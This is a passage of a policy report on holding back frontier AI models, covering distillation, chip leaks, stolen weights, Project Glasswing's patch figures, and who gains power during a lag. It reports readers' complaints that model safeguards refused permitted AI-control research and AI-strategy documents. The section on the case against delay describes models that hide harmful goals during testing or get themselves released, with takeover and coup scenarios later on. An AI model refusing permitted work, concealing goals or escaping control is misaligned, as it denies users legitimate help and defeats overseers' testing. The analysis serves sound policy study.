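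Renting leaves more evidence than smuggling, because the data centre has a contract and a paying customer. But operators keep this information private. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say. Enforcement therefore depends on operators checking who their customers are and who owns them. There is probably also a gap inside the United States because, as Tan notes, selling chips to a company operating there is not an export.

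The rule could end South-east Asia's data centre boom, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted rare earth exports in response to wider American controls. Tan adds that American intelligence agencies may learn about Chinese AI from customers of US cloud companies, and would lose that source if those customers left.

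### Distillation

A developer can also learn from a stronger model by collecting its answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers.

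In September 2026, three US security agencies accused those companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in July, at a meeting with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, quotes a US official as saying that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying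 that better engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

Counting exchanges cannot settle this dispute, because even a few good answers can help a lot in training another model. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 examples for training a large Alibaba model. But Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips.

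In the earlier comparison of closed and open models, the two newer open models caught up seven to eight months sooner than falling costs alone would predict, even if costs fell tenfold a year. That is a rough upper limit on the time the followers saved through distillation, published research and everything else they learned from the leaders. If distillation accounts for more than half of that time, as the US official's view implies, stopping it would add about four months or more to the lag.

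One recent case suggests a smaller effect. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could, although only about 200 organisations had access to it. Z.ai probably could not have collected many answers from Mythos Preview, though it may have learned from other American models.

Distillation shows up as a very large number of similar requests from many accounts, all aimed at the same skill. Anthropic has built systems to detect this pattern and shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. It has also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, which honest users in those groups must also pass. A developer can avoid most distillation by not releasing a model, but then every paying customer has to wait too.

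### Stolen weights

A single theft of a model's weights can end a lag for the thief in a day. RAND, an American research organisation, ranks AI companies' defences by the attackers they could probably stop:

- level 3 stops criminal groups and insiders;
- level 4 stops most standard operations by leading state-level hackers;
- level 5 stops most of the top-priority operations of the best of them.

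*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about level 3, which would leave their weights exposed to a determined state.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it allows only approved programs to run in certain systems, which is a level 4 measure. It also limits how fast data can leave its network, but level 4 requires the hardware to enforce that limit. OpenAI's policy requires extra security during development for any model the company expects to reach its highest danger level, but gives few details.

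Limiting the rate of outgoing data helps because weights are large files. At 10 megabits per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about nine days, which gives a security team time to notice. A successful theft may leave no further sign, because a state that wants the model for spying has no reason to announce it. None of the security lapses listed in *Closing the AI Security Gap* involved stolen weights, so there is little evidence for estimating how likely a theft is.

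Better security slows research and makes daily work harder for staff, who may resist it or leave. *Closing the AI Security Gap* therefore suggests first securing the most dangerous internal models, such as versions without safeguards, instead of protecting everything equally.

### Unauthorised use of early access

In April 2026, a group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, reportedly through permissions Anthropic had given a contractor. The group got the model with no lag, but it stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled, so the company could cut them off. It could not have done so if they had stolen the weights.

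The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations given early access. Suppose each organisation has a 1 percent chance of leaking access in a given year. A group of 50, roughly the size of Glasswing at its launch, would have a 39 percent chance of at least one leak, and a group of 200 would have an 87 percent chance. A smaller group is less likely to leak but gives fewer defenders a head start.

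The company can look for logins from unfamiliar places or use that does not fit an organisation's work. It can also require a separate account for each person and hold partners and contractors to the same security standards. Those requirements are hardest on small organisations and on the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software.

### Papers and staff

Ideas are harder to track than chips or accounts. A researcher who changes jobs may remember which experiments failed, and a published paper can save every other laboratory months of work. The clearest sign of a leak is that a competitor adopts a new method soon after its inventor does, but the competitor may have discovered it independently.

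Companies can publish less, and governments can require licences before foreign staff work with controlled technology. Both measures are expensive. Secrecy also keeps outside researchers from finding flaws in the methods, and foreign researchers whom a developer turns away may join its competitors. American officials tried to guard know-how after the Bucy report, but their list of controlled technologies grew too long to manage. An AI developer could more realistically keep a few important training methods secret for several months.

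### When another developer releases an equal model

Even if a company prevents every leak, its lag ends when someone else releases a model that is just as good. This happened to GPT-2 after six months. In 2026 the best open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the best public closed ones, so a twelve-month lag on a publicly known capability could lose five to eight months this way. Anyone can anticipate this by testing new models as they are released. If a matching model has open weights, no enforcement can restore the lag.

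A lag shorter than the leader's natural lead can hold without any agreement, but a longer one needs the cooperation of nearly every developer close to the frontier. Suppose five competitors will each release a model equal to the leader's at a random time in the next twelve months. On average, the first will arrive after two months. If two of the five agree to wait, the average rises only to three months, and if four agree, it rises to six. Most of the benefit comes from the last competitors to join, which also have the most to gain by staying out.

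American companies already cooperate in narrower ways, such as sharing signs of distillation and scoring jailbreaks. An agreement on release dates would be much harder, because each company would lose sales, and competitors that jointly delay products risk breaking competition law. Congress could solve both problems by requiring all American companies to wait, but it could not bind Z.ai or Moonshot AI.

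A long lag on a capability that Chinese developers can reach therefore needs Beijing's agreement. The Chengdu talks are a discouraging precedent, since they produced no commitments even on distillation. China also has little reason to help preserve an American lead, though it has more reason to agree to a shared delay on hacking tools that criminals could use against both countries. A deal that covered only the publication of weights would be fairly easy to check, because a developer cannot publish a model in secret. Checking what each side uses privately would be much harder.

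Neither government has taken a clear step towards such a deal. In November the US Commerce Department formally removed the export control category for AI model weights, which the Trump administration had never enforced. Trump's June order also ruled out using its testing arrangement to require a licence to release a model. The US government could still send a developer an individual order, as it did to Anthropic, but that would not help once the weights were public.

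China's government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, according to Reuters. Open weights suit that aim because factories can run the models themselves. China's offer in Chengdu to act against intellectual-property theft would not stop a company from publishing a model it had developed itself.

### Which leaks shorten a lag most

The table ranks the leaks by how much they would shorten a twelve-month lag aimed at Chinese developers.

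| Leak | Months lost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Equal model from another developer | 5 to 8 | measured gaps between models |
| Distillation | 4 or more if it is the main cause of catching up | disputed share of a 7-to-8-month head start |
| Rented chips | 2 to 5 | uncertain chip counts and the cost formula |
| Papers and staff | up to 4 if distillation is the main cause | the rest of the same head start |
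| Smuggled chips | 1 to 3 | uncertain chip counts and the cost formula |
| Stolen weights | 6 if a theft happens halfway through | average loss of 0.6 at an assumed 10 percent chance |
| Unauthorised early access | up to 12, but only for a few people | one known case |

The months cannot be added together, because chips, distillation and ideas partly determine when an equal model arrives. Only first place in the ranking is firm, since several organisations have measured the gap directly. The order of the next four could easily change. If distillation explains less than half of the head start, papers and staff would move above it, and a strictly enforced November rule would shrink the loss from rented chips. Stolen weights rank low only because a theft seems unlikely in any given year, and one successful theft would move them to the top.

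The ranking also depends on whom the lag is meant to hold back. A small criminal group that cannot train a leading model gains little directly from smuggled chips or distillation. It can wait for someone to publish such a model, or try to get access through a careless member of the early-access group.

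## Judging whether the delay makes people safer

A lag makes people safer only if defenders use the time. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, about five months passed before an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could also build complete exploits. By then, the maintainers of open-source software had patched at most about a sixth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. AI-assisted attacks rose that autumn, but they don't show whether the delay helped, because they mostly used old weaknesses that attackers could find without Mythos.

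### What a head start requires

Giving defenders a new model early is one way to use Toner's adaptation buffer, the time before a capability spreads widely. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the broader aim of reducing the harm expected from a capability once it has spread to a given extent. Measures that need no AI, such as plans for recovering from a major cyberattack, can also serve this aim.

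Early access works only if defenders get the model, can finish their repairs in the time available, and do not face attackers who already have something comparable. If defenders get access on date D, a repair takes R days, and attackers get an equally capable model on date A, the repair is in time when

D + R < A.

For Mythos Preview, D was April 7 and A was roughly early September, about 150 days later. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. R is therefore about 59 days after a maintainer receives a report, so reports had to arrive by early July to leave that much time before A. The two-week average is probably too low, because it includes only the few flaws that maintainers had already patched by May.

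Most defenders lacked access because Glasswing had only about 200 members. In October Anthropic expanded a separate programme for vetted security teams, with three levels of access, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). In a test, the safeguards still blocked 46 of 50 hacking tasks at the lowest level and none at the middle one. A team at the lowest level could analyse a flaw but rarely test a system the way an attacker would.

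Attackers may also get the capability before defenders do. Unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Glasswing launched. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* adds that no law required Anthropic to hold the model back, and that another company might have published the weights, which would have left defenders no head start.

### What Glasswing found and fixed

By May 22, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. In October, Anthropic reported that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic had found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity. Only some partners answered the survey behind these figures, and Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher.

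These totals count flaws found rather than fixed. Mozilla is the clearest case of a tester that did both. It fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, included over five times as many patches as usual in its latest release.

The records are better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The table combines the company's counts for May from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) with those in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and on the dashboard Anthropic updated in November (Anthropic, 2026).

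| Date | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Share of reported flaws patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| September 8 | 26,153 | about 2,550 | 421 | at most 17% |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The September row is the most relevant because GLM-5.3's abilities became known that month. The report count for September comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, which may be incomplete, so the true share could be lower than 17 percent. The share fell by November because Anthropic sent reports faster than maintainers could deal with them.

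From May to November, the number of possible flaws grew by about 2,800 a month, reports by 650 and patches by 100. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch everything already reported, although some reports are wrong or concern harmless bugs. Anthropic was also behind on reporting. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws as real, but of the findings Anthropic sent to those firms, it had passed only 1,862 on to maintainers, partly for lack of capacity. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

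Claude's severity ratings were too high. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 percent those ratings. Unchecked reports caused the most trouble. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, judged that 19 of 34 such reports were not security flaws and six were low-severity flaws, while nine were still waiting for a decision, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). But the outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed. So human checking saves maintainers' time, but it uses up some of the head start.

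The ledger implies that maintainers had fixed 4 percent of the 5,087 reported flaws. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted only 217 fixes in the ledger and called the result a staggering failure. But it compared the fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws, which is less fair because maintainers had not yet heard about most of them. The ledger probably misses many fixes, since VulnCheck found 442 publicly listed flaws credited to Anthropic. Anthropic's own count is higher, at 629, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic withholds details until each disclosure period ends.

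The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) made a similar complaint about the May results in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objecting that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic asked readers to trust data it would not release. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Mozilla's results are evidence against this second claim, though they compare Mythos only with an older Anthropic model.

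Who owns the code seems to matter more than which model finds the flaws. Companies using Anthropic's scanning tool with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By about the same date, maintainers of open-source projects had patched only 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. The companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. For open-source software, paying people to check and patch would probably have done more good than extending the hold by a few months.

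Governments used the time differently. Britain set aside £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for flaws across the economy and £60 million for a national network of defensive AI agents. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the US government's cybersecurity agency in 2027. The think tank accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but warns that restricting models can draw money and attention away from repairs.

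### The attacks of autumn 2026

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Attackers were using freely available hacking programs, which security teams had originally used to test their own defences, together with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The programs let an AI agent search a target quickly and exhaustively, for example for a forgotten password or key. They also generate a lot of conspicuous activity, so defenders can detect them fairly easily for now.

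The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers exploited, and judged that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Three weeks earlier, officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in patches (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true if attackers mostly used AI to find badly protected systems rather than new software flaws.

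If so, most of these attacks would have succeeded even if Glasswing had fixed every flaw it found or Mythos had been held back longer. Lawfare describes one hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two older models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 listed flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But the count would also be low if early access had worked as intended and defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them, or if attackers had easier options. The count also leaves out flaws that nobody has made public.

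Judging the delay would require knowing what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Far more defenders would have had it, but so would every attacker who could pay for it. The NCSC's David Chismon argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers (reported in Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An unrestricted release would therefore probably have favoured attackers at first. But attackers' tools, the open models and companies' efforts to detect AI all changed during the same months, so we cannot tell from the autumn figures how much harm the hold prevented, or whether it prevented any.

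The time available for repairs is also shrinking. On December 1 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and the NCSC wanted organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and patch within hours. Published patches add to the urgency, since GLM-5.3 has already turned several into working exploits.

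### Biological defences take longer

A software maker can send a patch to millions of computers at almost no cost, but a new vaccine needs trials and factories, and then people have to take it. Toner suggests working on a universal flu vaccine, for example, which would take years. In 2025 Toner judged that the buffer for biology had already begun, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. If open-weight models catch up in biology after four to eight months, as they have in general ability, the buffer will end long before such defences are ready.

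A government could respond by holding the capability back for years, but that would be very demanding. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. AI requires no comparable material. In biology, a short delay is better used for screening synthetic DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment, which take less time than developing a vaccine.

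A lag is easier to design for biology than for software security in one respect, because few people need detailed help with dangerous viruses, while programmers everywhere need to find flaws in their code. So a company can make its public model refuse requests for help with such viruses for years while giving vetted scientists a version that answers them. The restriction stops working once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

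### The case against delaying release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, published in AI Futures Notes around July 2026, challenges the policy most directly. It recommends against delaying a model's release unless the company also slows development and its own use of the model.

The main worry is that AI systems will take power, either for goals that no human has or on behalf of a few people. A company that delays releasing a model can still use it to do AI research and build a stronger successor. If the model has harmful goals, it can pass them on. The successor may be able to do the most damage after release, but testing it then is too late, because the earlier, less visible model has already shaped its goals. A successor that capable might also hide its goals during the test or find ways to get itself released. Competition would push the company to release it anyway, and someone could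 steal it.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, an AI called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, which company and government leaders defer to by December. The public's models are months behind, so few outsiders understand what is happening in time to act. *AI 2027* argues that wider release would let more people study the models, build defences and use AI to improve safety research.

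The author also warns of larger jumps in the capabilities available to the public. A hold that ends all at once causes such a jump, but a constant lag need not, because the public gets the same improvements in the same steps, only later. If capability doubles every four months, a two-month hold ends in a 1.4-fold jump and a twelve-month hold in an 8-fold jump. People then have to adapt to all of that progress at once, without having practiced with the intermediate models. A company could reduce the problem by releasing older or intermediate models on a regular schedule during the hold.

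The author makes two substantial concessions:

- Delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably reduces that risk in the short term. The author considers the effect over one to five years unclear and the longer-term effect likely to be bad, and thinks Mythos-level models pose little catastrophic risk.
- Releasing a model helps rivals, who can use it for their own AI research or train on its answers. This is plausibly the biggest cost of release, because it speeds up AI development and shrinks the leader's advantage. The author guesses that the benefits outweigh it, and suggests that safeguards against using a public model for frontier AI research could limit the cost.

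The paper concedes that a permanently large gap might be the best defence against misuse for some years, because defenders would always have much stronger models than attackers. But maintaining the gap would take discipline and a lot of money, and a sudden leak could leave the public facing a huge jump in capability.

### How well the objection fits 2026

Mythos Preview is a partial counterexample to the claim that delay leaves society unprepared. Anthropic announced what the model could do, and that alone had large effects. The US government set up tests for new models, and in June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform hacking within months. Software makers issued patches at record rates. People can prepare for a model they cannot use if the developer describes its abilities. The claim is much stronger when a company keeps the delay secret.

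However, announcing a model is no substitute for letting people use it. Amazon's researchers, for example, found the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards by using the model. The author doubts that giving a few partners access, as Glasswing did, brings most of the benefits of a full release.

One reader of the essay guessed that models inside companies pose a much greater takeover risk than released ones. If that is right, releasing a model sooner would mainly help outsiders notice the danger, and reducing the danger would require controls on what the company does internally. Another reader concluded that developers should delay development and internal use, as the essay's subtitle proposes.

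For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, the author would reverse the usual order and give the public a model before the company uses it for that research. This would prevent a hidden lead from building up, but rivals and attackers would get the model immediately. A developer may also need to use a model internally to find out how it behaves, and the author would prefer to start this with lower-stakes work than AI research.

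Delaying both public and internal use is safer in the short run, but the two delays need to be of similar length. Anthropic staff began using the first version of Mythos on February 24, 105 days before the public got Fable 5. In November, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before using new models in AI research, which would have covered only the start of that gap. Some laws have the same imbalance. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before releasing a frontier model, and the author fears that such rules slow public release without slowing internal use. Legislators could require the same assessment before a company uses the model to build its successor.

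The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly worry about different dangers. Toner's case for a buffer is about misuse, while the essay is mainly about losing control of AI and about a few people gaining too much power. Briefly withholding a model's hacking ability while releasing everything else fits both arguments fairly well, and Fable 5 came close to that design. Withholding a model's general abilities for a long time while its developer uses them freely is much harder to defend.

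### Measuring whether a delay helped

An evaluator needs to measure repairs, attacks and the gap inside companies. The table lists the main measurements and the best figures from 2026.

| Measurement | Sign that the delay helped | Figures from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws patched before an equal model spread | a large share | at most 17% of reported open-source flaws of all severities |
| Patches installed by users | most, before an equal model spread | unknown |
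| Attacks using flaws that early access uncovered | few, including after the hold | 2 of 442 listed flaws exploited |
| Harm to organisations with early access and to similar ones without | a smaller rise among those with access | unknown |
| Time between internal and public use | short and not growing | 105 days for Mythos |

Installing patches matters more than releasing them, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw is. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, even if hardly anyone has installed it. Software makers that deliver updates automatically could report each week how many users have the new version.

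Comparing organisations would come closest to showing cause and effect. The evaluator would take the change in serious breaches among those with early access and subtract the change among similar organisations without it. Suppose breaches fall from 20 to 18 per thousand organisations in the first group and rise from 20 to 26 in the second. Early access would then appear to have prevented eight breaches per thousand. Figures for the whole economy are less useful because many things besides a hold on one model could change them. For example, the law firm Mishcon de Reya cites Verizon figures in which 31 percent of breaches began with exploited software flaws, up from 20 percent a year earlier.

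Comparing Glasswing's members with other organisations could mislead. The members are unusually important targets, and other organisations also benefit when members fix widely used software. Attackers may also switch to organisations outside the programme, which would make early access look more effective than it was. If more organisations qualify than a company can admit at once, it could admit them in random order, which would remove the bias from picking the most important ones first.

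The comparison measures the value of early access, but anyone deciding on a delay also has to count the harm to those who waited. For each serious breach outside the early-access group, investigators could test whether the held-back model would have found the weakness in time and whether the public model missed it. They would then have to weigh those breaches against the attacks that a general release would have made possible, which they can only estimate.

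## Judging who gains power while the lag lasts

A lag can prevent attacks and still give a few people too much power. While it lasts, companies have better tools than the public, officials may decide which customers get those tools, and the country where the developers work can cut off its allies' access. Some remedies for one of these problems make another worse.

### Companies and the public

The internal-public gap is the difference between the best model a company uses internally and the best one the public can use. It matters most when the internal model can do AI research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety laboratory Apollo Research, describes how a company could then get further ahead of everyone else. AI researchers are its scarcest staff, but a model that does their work could give a company with hundreds of researchers the equivalent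 of tens of millions. The company would use them to build a better model, which would do better research, and whoever is ahead when this cycle starts would gain the most.

Such a company also has less reason to sell its best model. Its customers include competitors, who would get the same research tool, and the revenue may look small compared with the value of building the next model first.

The leader's advantage in capability may grow even if its lead in months does not. A rival might always match the leader's models three months later. But if AI makes the leader's research ten times faster, those three months contain thirty months of ordinary research. The delay would grow too if the rival depended on the leader's public models, or if the leader used its advantage to buy more chips and hire better staff. Outsiders who build no models are in the weakest position, because the models they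 are allowed to use limit how much their research can speed up.

*Model access for third-parties*, an essay from around the end of June 2026, estimates what this could mean for independent safety researchers and auditors. Its figures come from the AI Futures model, a forecast of how AI could accelerate its own development. A speed-up of 84 means software research goes 84 times as fast as it would without AI.

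| Projected date | Speed-up inside the company | Outsiders three months behind | Outsiders six months behind | Company's advantage over outsiders three months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | about 2 | about 1.5 | 1.4 times |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 | 9 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 | 20 times |

In February 2029, the company would do seven years' worth of unaided research in a month, while outsiders three months behind would do nine months' worth. The essay's author expects these model projections to overstate the gap, because outsiders will mostly do work that AI speeds up less than it speeds up software. The gap also widens only if progress is faster than exponential. If the speed-up doubled at regular intervals, a three-month lag would always leave outsiders slower by the same factor.

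### The gap in late 2026

The time between internal and public access has not clearly grown. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, and Anthropic's staff had Mythos for 105 days before the public got Fable 5. But companies can now do much more with a model while they keep it to themselves.

*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, August 2025) pointed to an unreleased OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in the leading school mathematics competition. Retraction Watch and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. Outside mathematicians could read the results but not use the model.

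On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. That was probably the safest choice, but it also meant that two companies and a few officials knew which systems were weak, while most people relying on those systems did not.

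There is some evidence of the feedback that Stix and colleagues describe. In November 2026 the evaluator METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. A doubling is far closer to the table's first row than to the other two. Outsiders cannot examine the estimate closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

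Some of the gap remains after a model is released. *Model access for third-parties* lists three further obstacles for outsiders: safeguards that may not apply to staff, high prices or usage limits, and no way to train the model for their own tasks. The author expected safeguards to matter little, but several readers disagreed, based on their own experience. One said that safeguards against hacking had become a huge problem for research on controlling AI systems, even with the older Opus 4.8. Another said that Fable 5 had refused to review documents on AI strategy. Vetted security teams can apply for a less restricted model, but one reader knew of no similar programme for people studying AI research itself.

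The company also decides how openly it restricts people. When Fable 5 first came out, Anthropic told users whenever a safeguard passed their request to an older model, except when it suspected distillation. Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible too on June 11, according to the Stimson Center. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that it had the right to decide.

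Companies, however, have a financial reason to release good models, because they need revenue to pay for chips and most of it comes from selling those models. *Model access for third-parties* put the chance that Mythos-level models would be the last generation on general sale at perhaps 10 percent. A long gap between internal and public models is therefore more likely if investors or a government will pay for development without public sales.

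### Officials and everyone else

Officials gain power from a lag when they choose who is exempt from it. They did this in June 2026 for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI at first offered to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. OpenAI did not name the customers or say what kinds of organisation they came from, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

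A list like this gives officials several ways to help friends and put pressure on opponents. A bank on the list can repair its systems or build new products weeks before a competitor off it. If a developer angers the government, its customers may wait longer for approval. Officials also learn in advance which companies will get a valuable tool, and that information is useful to anyone who trades shares. The commentator Paul Roetzer raised this last danger, as SmarterX reported. Altman accepted that a preview period for testing was reasonable but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

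No public evidence shows that officials chose the GPT-5.6 customers for political or financial reasons, but the names were secret, so nobody outside could check. When the limits ended in early July, a White House official disputed that the government had approved the release, saying no approval was necessary, according to Axios' July *Scoop* (2026). Officials can therefore control a release without taking responsibility for it.

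The fear of retaliation has some basis. The June order against Anthropic followed a public dispute with the government over military use of Claude, and some would call the order retaliation, according to an essay in War on the Rocks. Anthropic was also designated a supply-chain risk in that dispute. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that a federal court in California ruled in August that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but that an appeals court upheld a parallel one in September. Neither case concerned access to Fable 5, so the rulings show only that the risk is serious enough for judges to disagree about it.

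The government's written rules have not settled who may have early access. In August the White House finished the framework for the voluntary testing that President Trump had ordered in June, but showed it only to selected companies. Axios' August *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term, and that it was unclear who would count as a "trusted partner". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found the framework still unpublished in mid-October. Meanwhile, membership of the trusted partner programme had become possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

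### How a small group could seize power

Some researchers worry that exclusive access to advanced AI could help someone take over a government. In the 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that people who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that do those jobs could remove that check. The report describes three dangers: leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves, someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, and a small group could get capabilities that nobody else has.

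A lag contributes most directly to the last danger, since its purpose is to give some people capabilities before others. It can also make hidden loyalties harder to find, because fewer outsiders examine the model. Stix and colleagues add that a company whose research accelerates in secret could accumulate power unnoticed and disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

These arguments are about future systems. A model that finds software flaws cannot replace an army, and a few weeks of early access would not be enough for a coup. The danger grows with the length of the lag, the breadth of the capability and the secrecy around both. It is also greater if the people who get a model first help decide who gets it next, as officials can under Trump's June order. It would be safer for one agency to test the model and a separate body, answerable to Congress, to approve the partners.

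### Countries with and without access

Before 2026, Europeans rarely had to wait for the best models, and when they did, it was usually because of their own laws. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

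Most of these delays did not leave Europe behind the frontier. Judged by the top model on Epoch AI's index, the EU fell behind once, when Anthropic launched its Claude 3 Opus web app there 71 days late, though European developers could use the model through the API from the start. The UK did not fall behind by this measure. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act caused any, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable.

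In the first five months of 2026, companies did not delay or withhold any public release in the EU or UK, but they restricted several specialised or especially capable models, including Mythos, to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to access than European regulation. That would shift power to the US government, because European parliaments cannot amend a US Commerce Department order as they can a privacy law.

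The June cut-off lasted about a quarter as long as the Claude 3 Opus delay, yet caused far more alarm. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that politicians as different as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands called for Europe to control its own AI. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that the order damaged Washington's campaign to persuade other countries to adopt American AI. RUSI, a British defence think tank, says in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that decisions about who may use AI are quietly moving from open politics into national security.

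It is too early to say whether allies will act on these complaints. Konwinski points out that training a new frontier model can cost billions of dollars, and politicians can demand independence without funding it. The Stimson Center thinks some countries may turn to Chinese AI instead. Chinese models are several months behind the best American ones, but a hospital or power company might accept that because nobody can switch off an open-weight model it runs itself. That protection becomes more attractive the more often Washington cuts off allies.

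### When holding others back prevents something worse

Wider access does not always spread power more evenly. A model that can break into networks helps criminal gangs and invading armies as well as small businesses, and the strongest attackers may have the money to use it on the largest scale. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes security officials' fear that giving everyone very capable AI would weaken the state's control over violence. Few people who distrust governments would want private armies to gain that control, even if they would welcome the state losing some of it.

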